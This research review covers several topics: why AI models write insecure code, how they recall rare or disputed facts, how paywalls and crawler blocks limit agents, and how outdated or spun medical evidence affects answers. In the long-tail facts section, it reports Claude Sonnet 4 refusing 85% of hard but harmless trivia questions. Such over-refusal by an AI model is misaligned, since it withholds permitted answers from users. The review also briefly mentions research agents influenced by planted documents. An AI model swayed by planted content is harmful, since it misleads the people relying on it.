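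In a small check for copying, the same researchers gave the two models questions from Stack Overflow and compared their code with the accepted answers. On an automatic measure of shared wording, the models' code was about 41% similar to the accepted answers and 73% similar to each other's. This makes wholesale copying of the accepted answers unlikely, though a model can repeat one bad setting without copying the rest of a script.

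None of these studies isolates the effect of learning from faulty public code, and no published experiment on shell commands or server settings seems to do so either. A researcher could train one model on tuning guides that recommend a setting like tcp_tw_recycle and another on the same guides without that advice, then ask both to configure a busy server. It is reasonable to suspect that models pick up commands people copy without understanding in the same way as they pick up faulty Python, but the size of the effect is unknown.

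### Other reasons for insecure code

Models may write insecure code because users don't ask for secure code. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, tested this with 100 descriptions of web apps. Claude Code and Codex each built every app twice, once from the plain description and once with an added paragraph of security requirements, such as storing passwords with a strong hashing method. Scanners reported 35% fewer problems per app with the added requirements, and the reduction was about the same for both agents. Serious problems in the code that the agents wrote themselves fell by nearly half.

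Each agent used the same model for both versions, so its training data can't explain the difference between them. The models could write safer code but often didn't unless asked. They may still have inherited this tendency from public code. A model that can protect a form against attack may leave the protection out by default because most of the forms it was trained on had none.

But the added paragraph also roughly doubled the number of outside software packages that the apps relied on, which brought in more known vulnerabilities. Asking for secure code does not always help, either. When Firouzi and colleagues added the word "secure" to their requests, the share of secure scripts rose to 17% for GPT-4o but only to 8% for Gemini. Andročec cites another study of five models and four programming languages, in which security prompts changed the kinds of vulnerabilities but did not significantly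 reduce their number.

The way developers reward models in post-training could also contribute to insecure code. If the reward depends only on tests of whether a program works, a safe version and an unsafe one earn the same. Training then does nothing to encourage protections, and may even discourage them if the extra code sometimes breaks a test. The large gap between working code and secure code in the tests by Wu and colleagues fits this explanation, but it fits equally well with faults inherited from public code or prompts that don't mention security. Separating the effect of the reward from the other two would require training the same model with and without security tests in the reward, while keeping the training corpus and the prompts the same.

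## What do models retain of facts that are rare or disputed in public sources?

Models recall facts that appear in few training documents, which researchers call long-tail facts, much less reliably than common ones. The name of a famous bridge may appear thousands of times in the training data, but the founding year of a small museum only once or twice. When public sources disagree about a fact, models often recall only one version.

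### Why repetition helps

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word of a text through many tiny adjustments to its weights. A fact that appears in thousands of documents is reinforced by thousands of adjustments in the same direction. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews research on rarer facts, which produce only a few adjustments. Later adjustments for unrelated text can overwrite these, and common facts interfere with rare ones because they share the same weights.

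Training also rewards plausible guesses. If a text describes an obscure person born in 18th-century France, a model that has not learned who the person was can still do fairly well by predicting "peasant". This is one reason a model that lacks a fact tends to give a plausible wrong answer instead of no answer.

### Counting the documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) made an early large-scale measurement of this effect. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer. A document counts toward "In what city was the poet Dante born?" if it mentions both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of the questions that had around ten such documents and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000. The counts are rough,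 since only a third of the documents in a sample of 300 contained enough information to answer the question.

Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves, since people who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on those questions. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on a large web corpus, then trained it again from scratch without the documents they had counted for a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many documents. The two models differed little on questions about rare facts, because the first had already done badly on them. The second model trained on about 30% less text, which made it slightly weaker in general, but the large drop was probably caused by the missing documents.

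Newer studies count the relevant documents more carefully. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) tested small models whose entire pre-training corpus is public, and used another model to check that each counted document answered the question. Accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with more than 50 such documents as on questions with one to five. The smallest models, with 561 million weights, got almost no questions right, and their accuracy did not rise with the number of documents.

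A single document in the training corpus is often not enough for a model to learn a fact. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (Kusuma, Qorib and Ng, 2026) tested Pythia, an open model with 12 billion weights, on trivia questions that at least one document in its training corpus could answer. The model got about 31% of them right. The probabilities it gave its answers were nearly the same whether or not the corpus contained the information, so users could not use them to tell when the information was missing.

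Models depend less on repetition if they can read a source while answering. In tests by Gu and colleagues, one model correctly answered 23% of a set of real Google queries from memory and 49% when given a relevant passage from its training corpus. An agent still has to find such a passage, and a standard search method tested by Kandpal and colleagues was slightly worse at retrieving documents about rare facts.

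### Estimating a model's size from rare facts

A model can't work out a museum's founding year from other knowledge, so it has to store the year, and larger models can store more such facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses this to estimate model sizes that developers keep secret. Its test has 1,400 questions, sorted into seven tiers of difficulty with the help of six reference models of increasing ability. For example, a question is in the third tier if the third reference model answers it correctly and the second doesn't.

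Across 93 open-weight models, each tenfold increase in the number of weights added about 16 percentage points to the score. Li estimates from GPT-5.5's score that it has 4.7 trillion weights, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. An earlier version produced less stable estimates. In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC found that the earlier version's scoring did not match the published description and that its estimates for the largest models depended heavily on the penalty for wrong answers. Li then removed the penalty.

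Another of Li's results matters more for agents that work from memory. Open-weight models released in 2026 scored about the same as those of the same size released in 2023. Models of a given size have become much better at reasoning over that time, but apparently not at storing rare facts.

The results also suggest that a subject's fame matters less than how many documents state the fact in question. For subjects with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models got the name right 73% of the time and the founding or opening year only 47%. For the most obscure subjects, the figures were 30% and 26%. Li's explanation is that thousands of pages mention a famous bridge without saying when it opened. This explanation fits the document counts above, but Li did not count documents.

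This test counts a refusal the same as a wrong answer, so a model can score low even if it retains the facts. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51%, compared with 73% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the fifth tier, Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer 85% of the questions, compared with 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

A model may also fail to recall a fact it has stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to just before the answer and asked it to continue, or replaced the last sentence with a question. They then asked four questions about the fact without the passage, two of them in reverse. For instance, a model might know where the band Oasis played its first gig but be unable to say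 which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 25% to 33% of them when they had to answer immediately. Rare facts were only a few percentage points less likely to be stored than popular ones, but often more than 25 points less likely to be recalled. Reasoning before answering let the models recall 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had otherwise failed to recall.

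These figures probably overstate how much of the public record a model stores, because developers favour Wikipedia in training and the original passage may contain hints that help a model guess. On Li's hardest tier, which includes computer scientists whom few researchers cite, the best models answered only 22% to 28% of questions, and reasoning did not help. Those models may never have stored most of the facts they missed.

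### When public sources disagree

Most tests of recall accept only one answer to each question. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ElephantBench, which tests models on facts for which public sources give different answers. For example, one website gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910, and another gives 27 August. Models that mention both dates usually identify the second as the date of her baptism.

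The researchers started with low-scoring web pages that an automated quality filter would have removed before training. They used one model to find pairs of pages that contradict each other and another to write questions about them. They kept a question only if human reviewers approved it and independent public sources supported each answer. This left 1,094 questions about 402 separate disagreements.

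The test is closed-book, meaning that models answer from memory without documents or a search tool. The instructions tell them to give every value they recall if reputable sources differ, so a model that gives one answer has had the chance to give both. Another model then sorts each response into one of three groups:

- complete recall (C), if it gives all the accepted answers and no wrong one;
- partial recall (P), if it gives some of the accepted answers and no wrong one;
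- failed recall (F), if it gives none of them or endorses a wrong one.

A fourth measure, conditional completeness, covers only the responses that did not fail:

K = C / (C + P)

Kimi K3, an open-weight model, had the best result of the 32 models tested. Its K is 52.38 / (52.38 + 45.25), or 53.65%, so when it recalled the fact at all, it gave every account a little more than half the time. The table shows its results with those of four other models.

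| Model | Complete (C) | Partial (P) | Failed (F) | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% | 8.8% |

The larger Qwen model is about 200 times the size of the smaller one and fails far less often, but most of its answers still leave out an account. A test with one accepted answer could miss this problem, because a partial answer that matches the accepted one counts as correct.

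Reasoning helps some models a good deal. It raised complete recall by 14 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol but slightly lowered it for the two smallest Qwen3.5 models in that comparison. The smallest model gave both 1817 and 1818 as Frederick Douglass's birth year without reasoning, but with reasoning it gave only 1818, as the accepted year.

Consulting several models would not always reveal the missing account either. Even if someone could pick the best of the 32 responses to each question, 206 questions (18.8%) would still lack a complete answer.

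### How the number of sources affects recall

Pan and colleagues also counted how many documents in a public web corpus support each account, excluding those they had used to write the question. They estimated how recall changes with each count, holding the other constant. The changes below are for a one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of the document count.

| More documents for | Complete recall | Partial recall | Failed recall |
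|---|---|---|---|
| The more common account | −4.0 points | +14.2 points | −10.2 points |
| The less common account | +15.1 points | −15.4 points | +0.3 points |

Models fail less often when more documents present the dominant account, but most of the additional answers are partial. When more documents present the minority account, models give complete answers more often, but their failure rate is almost the same.

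The public corpus stands in for the mostly undisclosed corpora that the models learned from, and it may be a reasonable substitute. Kandpal and colleagues compared five public corpora and found that facts common in one were usually common in the others. But their trivia questions cover better-known facts than ElephantBench does, and corpora may differ more in how they cover obscure facts.

The counts also can't prove that extra documents improve recall. Some disagreements are famous, which could increase both the number of documents about them and the chance that a model mentions both sides. Of the 32 models, 23 gave both sides of the well-known scientific debate over whether the Little Ice Age was global or regional. None gave both reported years for Mary Leakey's discovery of the Laetoli footprints.

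### When an error outnumbers its correction

None of these studies tested what a model learns in a field where a common error appears on many more pages than its correction. The model would probably often repeat the error and leave out the correction. More copies of the error would then make the model more likely to answer, but it would mention the correction more often only if more documents stated it. The Linux setting tcp_tw_recycle could be an example, since many sources recommend it and few people read the warning about it.

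ElephantBench only partly supports this inference, because it does not score which account is true. Each answer has an independent source, but that shows only that somebody reported it, and both sources could be wrong. The benchmark also counts recall as partial whether a model gives only the common account or only the rare one. The paper's examples suggest that models usually give the common one. When asked the price of the Freedom 251, 24 models gave partial answers, nearly all of which gave the widely reported figure of about $4 and left out a report of $7. Another question concerns a corrected vote count in New Zealand's parliament, with reports of 78 and 80 votes in favour. No model gave both numbers, but the published score does not show how many gave the corrected one.

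However, a correction may not need to appear on more pages than the error. Developers often include Wikipedia several times in a training corpus, so a correction there could have more influence than one on an ordinary page. An error in a single prominent source also does not necessarily mislead a model. Li found that some answers taken from Wikidata, a public database of facts, were wrong. After Li corrected them, those questions moved to an easier tier, because models' correct answers had been marked wrong.

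## How much research do paywalls and crawler blocks hide from an agent?

An agent can look up a fact that its model never learned, but only if it can open a document that states the fact. Much of the research literature is behind paywalls. Many websites also block automated visitors, sometimes from pages that people can read for free.

### A search for 102 known articles

To count what an agent misses, researchers need a complete list of what it should have found. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used a list of 102 journal articles from an earlier review led by Schultz. The articles all contain the phrase "Spanish plume", the name of a weather pattern linked to severe thunderstorms in western Europe. In July and August 2026, the team asked five AI tools to find as many such articles as they could, without using the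 review.

| Tool | Type | Articles found |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Coding agent | 42 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | Online assistant | 40 |
| Gemini Deep Research | Online assistant | 16 |
| Claude Code | Coding agent | 15 |
| Claude (web version) | Online assistant | 7 |

Together, the five tools found 57 articles. Gemini's total may be too low, because it reported 35 articles but named only 16. The tools did not all have the same login and browser settings, so the table isn't a fair ranking.

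In a second, better-controlled test, Codex and Claude Code each ran the same search twice. For one run, the researchers cleared the browser's cookies and used no university account, and for the other they first signed in to the University of Manchester's journal and database subscriptions. Codex found 42 articles without the login and 82 with it, and Claude Code found 15 and 79. Most of the extra articles were on Wiley's platform, which has 62 of the 102 articles. Codex went from finding 21 of those 62 to 53, and Claude Code from 12 to 53.

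Both runs used the same prompt, and gains of 40 and 64 articles are too large to be explained by chance. But each agent did each run only once, so repeating the runs could change the numbers by a few articles. The test also covers only one topic and an unusual task. Most of the 102 articles mention the plume only in passing, and access probably matters more for finding every passing mention than for finding the main results.

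Missing articles can also limit what an agent does next. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes agents that chose their research problems and techniques from the articles they had collected. It reports that literature the agents could not access contributed nothing, so they could not build on results that appeared only there.

### What stopped the agents

Subscriptions were one of the barriers. Without the login, neither coding agent could read paywalled journals or use Web of Science, a large database of research articles.

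Some sites also blocked automated visitors. Google Scholar interrupted Codex with a CAPTCHA and cut Claude Code off after 15 results. The American Meteorological Society makes its journal articles free one year after publication, but its website rejected Claude Code's requests. Before the login, Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles on the list. The site let Codex in, and Codex found eight.

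The university login got the agents past some of these blocks as well as the paywalls, and Al Kalbani and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't separate the two effects. Claude Code's rise from 15 to 79 therefore reflects the login's combined effect, and the share due to paywalls alone is unknown.

Another barrier is that some databases search only part of each article. A search for "Spanish plume" returned 11 results in Web of Science, which covers only titles, abstracts and keywords, and 183 in Google Scholar, which searches the full text. An agent that relied on Web of Science would miss passing mentions in the body of an article, even if it had every subscription.

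The last barrier is that some older articles are available only as scanned images. Wiley provides articles in the journal *Weather* from before about 2005 this way, with only the reference list and basic details as text, so a search can't match a phrase in the rest of the article. The five tools found two of the 11 *Weather* articles from that period, compared with seven of the 11 from other journals. Making the scans free would not help until someone converted them to text.

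The AI tools made mistakes even when they had the articles. The researchers gave three tools all 102 as files and asked which ones discussed the plume in depth. The tools identified all 18 that did, but they also wrongly included between 40% and 79% of the articles that only mentioned it in passing. The original definition describes the plume as warm, dry air above a moist layer, but several later articles call the plume itself a moist layer, and one tool's summary repeated this error.

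### Studies missed despite open access

The data in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (Lau and Golder, 2025) point to something other than paywalls as the reason AI tools found 39.5% of the relevant studies while traditional searches found 94.5%. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), which cites that paper, describes the AI tools as limited to open-access literature, so the figures seem to show an even larger effect of paywalls.

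Lau and Golder tested the research tool Elicit on four reviews of health research that experts had already completed. Elicit searches the Semantic Scholar index, which lists both closed and open papers, for the 500 papers that best match a question. It then screens them against a set of criteria. On average, Elicit found 39.5% of the eligible studies across the four reviews.

Across the four reviews, Elicit left out 125 publications that the experts had included. It retrieved 34 of these and then screened them out. Of the 91 it never retrieved, 76 were in its index. Paywalls can't explain why it missed 51 of those 76, because they were open access. Lau and Golder conclude that Elicit's searching was a bigger problem than its access to journals.

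The 39.5% therefore mainly measures how well one tool searched in early 2025, and it doesn't show what clinical answers an agent would give. The figure is also becoming outdated, since Elicit now advertises that it can screen up to 40,000 records.

Weidener and colleagues, who all work for the company that built the research agent they describe, have better support for their claims about differences between fields. They cite 2018 estimates that more than 80% of the literature is open in astronomy and tropical medicine, but less than 10% in pharmacy and chemical engineering. Open publishing has grown since then, but an agent limited to open articles will still miss much more in some subjects than in others.

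### What open articles repeat from closed ones

Paywalls may hide less research than they seem to, because researchers with subscriptions describe the results of closed articles in open ones. Hook (2026), in *The machine use of human beings*, calls this "human mining" and estimates how much of the closed literature it makes accessible to a program that can read only open articles.

The estimate covers 124 million journal articles published between 1945 and 2025. Hook counts 86.5 million of them as closed, including those that are free on a publisher's website but carry no licence for reuse. A closed article counts as reachable if at least one open article cites it. This generously assumes that each article has a single result worth citing and that one citation is enough to convey it, so the estimate is an upper limit on what open articles can reveal.

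44% of closed articles are reachable through an open article that cites them. Another 41% have never been cited, and about 14% are cited only by other closed articles. Newer articles are more often reachable. Of all articles published in 2020, 79% are either open or cited by an open article.

The delay has also shrunk. For closed articles from 1990, the median time until an open article cited them was thirteen years. It was seven years for articles from 2000, three for 2010 and one for 2020. The last figure may rise slightly, since articles from 2020 have not had time to show long delays. Because researchers' citing habits have stayed much the same, Hook attributes the change to the growth of open publishing, which accounted for 61% of articles in 2025.

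Citations can leave out much of what a paper reports. In 2000, the physicist David Smith and colleagues reported the first metamaterial (an artificial structure) that responds in reverse to both electric and magnetic fields. By the end of 2025, 2,066 open articles had cited their paper. From the earliest of these, a reader can learn what the experiment demonstrated, that the team combined metal rings with wires, and that other physicists disputed the interpretation. The reader can't learn the frequencies at which the material worked, the exact shape of its repeating unit or anything from the figures.

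Some of the citations are also wrong. Two articles from 2005 credit the paper with demonstrating negative refraction, in which light or another wave bends the opposite way from usual. A different paper, published a year after the credited one, reported that demonstration. An agent that relied on the two articles would give the wrong source, and if asked to rebuild the device, it would lack the measurements.

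About a third of open articles carry licences that forbid commercial use or adapted versions. If an AI developer leaves these articles out, few results from paywalled articles disappear entirely, because most are cited by at least one other open article. But each result appears in about half as many places. This could matter for training, since models recall a fact more reliably when many documents state it.

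Hook works for Digital Science, which owns Dimensions, the database behind these figures. The analysis does not break them down by field or language, and it checks the content of the citing sentences only in the metamaterial example.

The weather test and the citation model measure different losses. An agent that needs a well-known result may find it restated in an open article, but restatements won't help if the agent needs every article on a subject, the exact method, or a result that nobody has cited.

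### Crawler blocks since 2023

Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away by naming them in a file called robots.txt, but a crawler can ignore the request. In August 2023, OpenAI announced that it would honour such requests, and other developers introduced similar arrangements for their own crawlers.

*terms.txt* (2026) reports that between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text in widely used training corpora that was covered by restrictions on AI crawlers rose from almost nothing to more than 5%. For text from the most actively maintained websites, the share rose to more than a quarter.

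Later counts show that large sites block far more often than small ones. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that 10.6% of the million most-visited websites fully blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data, compared with 25.2% of the top thousand. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026) found that, among the 10,000 most popular sites, 16.8% of those with a readable robots.txt file blocked GPTBot. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, found that only 11 of 569 startup websites (1.9%) blocked it.

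These samples differ too much to show a trend. A series from TechnologyChecker, based on data from the internet company Cloudflare, suggests that requests not to crawl are increasing slowly. Over the year from September 2025, the share of robots.txt files that fully block GPTBot rose from 7.15% to 8.11%. The share that explicitly allows it rose much faster, from 2.51% to 7.69%.

Many sites that refuse to supply training data still let an agent look things up. AnswerIndex found that only 6.7% blocked OAI-SearchBot, which OpenAI uses for search. A model may therefore not have been trained on a page that an agent can open during a task.

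Reliable news sites are among the most likely to block training crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4% of outlets that a media-rating service scores high for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those it scores low. In FineWeb, a public training corpus built from web pages, the share of text from the high-scoring outlets fell from 0.46% in the 2020 release to 0.26% in the 2025 release. This drop fits the blocking pattern, but the blocks may not have caused it. The same study found no decline in the corpus's educational quality. The share of text that an automatic scorer rated as educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards.

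Counts of robots.txt files can't show what an agent will be able to read. Some crawlers skip the file, and *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) reports that OpenAI and xAI did so in its tests of AI search. Some sites also block visitors at the network level, whatever their robots.txt file permits. According to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), Cloudflare, which carries more than 16% of internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025.

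Journals and archives often block crawlers to keep their websites running. Mulvany, of the medical publisher BMJ, describes more than 100 million bot requests in three weeks from data centres in Hong Kong and Singapore. Bots had come to outnumber human readers and were slowing the sites down. These defences can also block welcome visitors. According to the Open Scholarship Policy Observatory, Cloudflare protection at MIT Press, an open-access publisher, stopped the Internet Archive from saving copies of its pages. An AI agent looking up one free article can run into the same defences as a crawler trying to copy the whole site.

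### Licences and open publishing

Publishers can block crawlers in general but sell access to particular companies. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Washington Post*, *Le Monde* and several other newspapers allowed OpenAI's crawlers under licensing deals while blocking those of its competitors. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Reuters and *Time* now admit only approved crawlers. Two agents with equally capable models can then give different answers because only one developer has paid for the source.

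A university login also works under a licence, which the library pays for. The login gave the agents in the weather test access to many more articles, but it does not automatically let a developer train a commercial model on them. Hook notes that some countries allow researchers to analyse subscription articles by computer for non-commercial purposes. Other uses generally need the publisher's agreement.

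Open-access mandates, under which funders or universities require researchers to make their papers free to read, address paywalls, but mostly for new work. About 61% of articles from 2025 are open, compared with 30% of all articles published since 1945. A mandate also doesn't ensure that agents can access the website, as happened with the weather society's free journals, or that the licence permits commercial training.

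### Extracting facts without the wording

*Project Alexandria* (Schuhmann, Rabby and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to share the facts in closed articles without sharing their text. Copyright protects how an author expresses a fact, but not the fact itself. A language model would read an article a paragraph at a time and record the things mentioned, their properties and the relations between them. The resulting "Knowledge Units" would keep a measurement or a causal claim but leave out the author's sentences. Anyone could then publish the units, and an agent could search them.

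Schuhmann and colleagues base their legal argument on German law, which allows temporary copies for data mining under certain conditions, and on American court rulings that accepted the copying of whole books to make them searchable. They concede that American fair use depends on the circumstances of each case, so a publisher could still sue.

To test how much information the units preserve, the team had a model write multiple-choice questions about research texts. Other models then answered them with no text, with the original text, or with only the units. The paper reports that the units preserve about 95% of the facts, but that figure includes credit for questions that models can answer without reading anything. On biomedical abstracts, for example, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 42% with no text, 97% with the abstract and 93% with the units. The abstract raised the score by 55 points and the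 units raised it by 51, so the units provided about 93% of the benefit of reading the original.

Abstracts are usually free to read, so the results for whole papers matter more. On medical papers, the same model scored 47% with no text, 82% with the units and 94% with the whole paper, so the units gave about 74% of the improvement that the paper did. Across three models and two fields, this share ranged from roughly 70% to 90%.

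Such units could supply the frequencies that later citations of the metamaterial paper omit, provided that the paper's text states them. They would be less useful for describing the device's shape, because diagrams, tables and mathematical proofs don't convert well, as Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge. The model can also make mistakes during extraction, and an agent that can't open the original can't check the units against it.

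## How do closed, missing and outdated sources affect medical answers?

Paywalls are only one of the problems with the medical literature. Advice that was right ten years ago may be wrong today, some trials are never published, and some published papers exaggerate their results. Journals retract (withdraw) papers because of fraud or serious errors, but copies usually remain online.

Many doctors now use AI tools to look up medical evidence. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary of a study in *JAMA*, reports that more than 950,000 American clinicians asked the AI tool of the same name 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026. About a third of the questions were about treatment, where an outdated or exaggerated source can directly affect what a patient receives.

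### Abstracts instead of full articles

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, tested how much worse models perform when they have only abstracts, the summaries that are usually free to read even when the full paper is paywalled. They started with 100 systematic reviews from Cochrane, an international organisation that specialises in them. In a systematic review, experts collect the studies on a question and judge what they show together.

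The team turned the reviews' findings into 284 questions about whether a treatment makes an outcome higher, lower or no different. A model could also answer that the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient. They gave 24 models the studies behind each finding, using full text for the 114 articles that were open for reuse and abstracts for the other 215. The best model, DeepSeek V3, agreed with the experts on 62.4% of the questions.

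The researchers then repeated the test with abstracts only. Most of the best models did worse, and DeepSeek R1 lost 4.8 percentage points. But most of the weakest models improved, by as much as 24.8 points for the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-70B. Polzak and colleagues suggest that weaker models struggle with long texts, so the extra pages lowered their scores.

The test probably understates how much strong models would gain from reading closed articles in full. Its developers dropped findings if the available text lacked the necessary numbers. For closed articles, only the abstract was available, so the test left out most questions that required the rest of the article.

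Having the full text also doesn't ensure that a model will judge a study well. One question was about daily COVID-19 testing versus ten days of isolation for people exposed at school. The Cochrane reviewers called the effect on infections uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the estimate was imprecise. DeepSeek V3 had the full article but answered that there was no difference, and none of the other models got the question right either.

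This experiment can't show how paywalls affect training, because the models had already finished training and all the full articles came from open sources.

### Two studies that did not test paywalls

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Errors in AI-Assisted Retrieval of Medical Literature*, found that chatbots' error rates differed between journals in a way that might look like an effect of paywalls. They took ten recent articles from each of four leading medical journals, gave each abstract to the free versions of five chatbots, and asked each chatbot for ten related references. They checked whether the original article cited each reference and whether the reference's identifiers and link were correct. Of the 2,000 references, 47.8% failed every check. The failure rate was 56.0% for articles from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and about 45% for the other three journals combined.

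But these journals published the starting articles, while the references could come from anywhere. The chatbots also found nearly as many relevant references for the *New England Journal* (104 of 500) as for the *BMJ* (112 of 500). The gap was wider for correct DOIs, the permanent identifiers of articles (125 for the *New England Journal* and 170 for the *BMJ*). Gao and colleagues suggest that the *New England Journal*'s shorter abstracts gave the chatbots less information. Abstract length may be part of the reason, although *JAMA* has the longest abstracts of the four and did not get the best results. The study did not compare open with closed references or change what any model had learned.

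In another study, published in *BMJ Open*, researchers suggested limited access as a possible cause of poor answers but did not test it. In February 2025, they asked five chatbots 250 questions in total about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Experts judged 49.6% of the answers problematic, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. The researchers had worded the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, so the rate for ordinary questions may be lower.

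BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026) gives the researchers' explanation for the poor answers. Chatbots learn from forums and social media as well as science, and the science is mostly limited to publicly available articles, which make up 30% to 50% of published studies. The explanation is plausible, but the study did not check whether answers were worse on subjects with more closed research. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance, but these subjects differ in many ways besides access.

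### Advice that has changed

Cochrane updates many of its reviews as new trials appear, and sometimes the conclusion changes. In 2011, its reviewers found too little evidence to tell whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019, they had concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk, though the benefit may be small.

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, collected 512 questions on which Cochrane's verdict had changed. Without giving them any documents, they asked eight models whether the evidence supported each claim, refuted it or was insufficient. They scored the answers separately against the old and new verdicts.

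Six of the eight models matched the old verdicts better than the new ones, though one did so by a tiny margin. Llama 3.3 did better on the new verdicts by 7.4 points out of 100, the largest difference in either direction. Depending on the model, 32% to 41% of answers matched the outdated verdict.

However, random guessing among the three options would also produce the outdated verdict about a third of the time. The models' scores on the new verdicts, 26 to 35 points, were also close to the 33 or so expected from guessing. The test is therefore good evidence that these models did not know the current verdicts, but only weak evidence that they had retained the old ones.

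Results from a larger set of 16,501 questions also fit the idea that models know older medicine better. Average scores were lower on questions from every year after 2016 than on those from any earlier year. Vladika and colleagues also searched the public training corpus of one of the models, OLMo 2, and found that the titles of older reviews appeared more often than those of newer ones. Older reviews have had more time to spread across the web, and this may make them easier for models to recall. But the researchers did not test this by changing the corpus, and the newer questions may simply be harder.

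The models' training data ran into 2023, and most of the new verdicts were published earlier, so the cut-off date can't explain most of the errors. In another test, giving the models the first search result from PubMed, a public index of medical research, improved their answers. An agent that searches can therefore avoid some of these errors if it finds the newer review.

### Trials that never reach a journal

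Researchers and journals tend to favour positive findings, as Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Caught in the Web of Words*. A trial that finds no benefit may therefore go unpublished, making the treatment look better than it is.

Suppose ten trials of equal size compare a useless drug with a placebo. The drug's measured benefits vary by chance: +6, +4, +3, +1, 0, 0, −1, −3, −4 and −6 points on a symptom scale, for an average of zero. If journals publish only the four best results, the average published benefit is 3.5 points. An agent that has every journal subscription and reads every published paper correctly will still conclude that the drug works.

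Opening up journals can't solve this problem, because the missing results were never in them. An agent could search public registries, where researchers record trials before they begin, and notice that some have no published results, but it still wouldn't know what those trials found. To measure how the missing results affect medical answers, researchers could ask a model about a treatment twice, first giving it only the published trials and then adding the unpublished ones. Regulators' files could supply some of the missing results.

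### Spin in published abstracts

The pressure to report good news also affects how researchers write up the trials they do publish. Some use spin, which is wording or selective reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. Yun and colleagues cite a study of trials that found no statistically significant effect on their main outcome. About 60% of those trials' abstracts contained spin.

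Their own experiment used 30 abstracts with spin from cancer trials. Researchers in an earlier study had rewritten each one without spin, kept its length within 25 words of the original and replaced the treatments' names with "treatment A" and "comparator B". One original concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" as the comparator, with results "slightly favoring" it. The rewritten version said that treatment A was not more effective.

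Yun and colleagues asked 22 models to read both versions and rate from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. On average, the models rated the treatment 3.38 points higher when the abstract contained spin. Part of this difference may be a reasonable response to new information, because some rewritten abstracts also included unfavourable results that the originals had left out. But the human experts in the earlier study judged the same pairs and rated the treatment only 0.71 points higher when the abstract contained spin.

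Many of the models could recognise spin when asked to look for it. They classified 67% of the abstracts correctly on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97% correctly. When the researchers told the models to check for spin before rating the treatment, the average difference fell from 3.38 to 1.14 points. Like these models, the research agents misled by planted documents could recognise a problem and still be influenced by it.

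Spin can also reach patients who never see the abstract. The researchers had all 22 models rewrite the abstracts in plain language, then asked three models to rate the treatments from these summaries. When the original abstract contained spin, the ratings were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher, depending on the rating model.

A second test covered 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, and this time GPT-4o removed the spin. The effect was smaller, with an average difference of 1.99 points. No human experts rated these abstracts, so the models can't be compared with people. All the models in both tests are now old, and newer ones may be more sceptical.

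These results are another reason to give agents access to full articles. Spin is well documented in abstracts, and an agent that can read only the abstract can't check its claims against the detailed results.

### Retracted papers

A model may have learned a paper's findings without learning that the journal later retracted the paper. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had been widely discussed online. The models had no web access, but every paper had been retracted at least nine months before their training data ended. Each model recognised only 12% to 18% of the papers as retracted.

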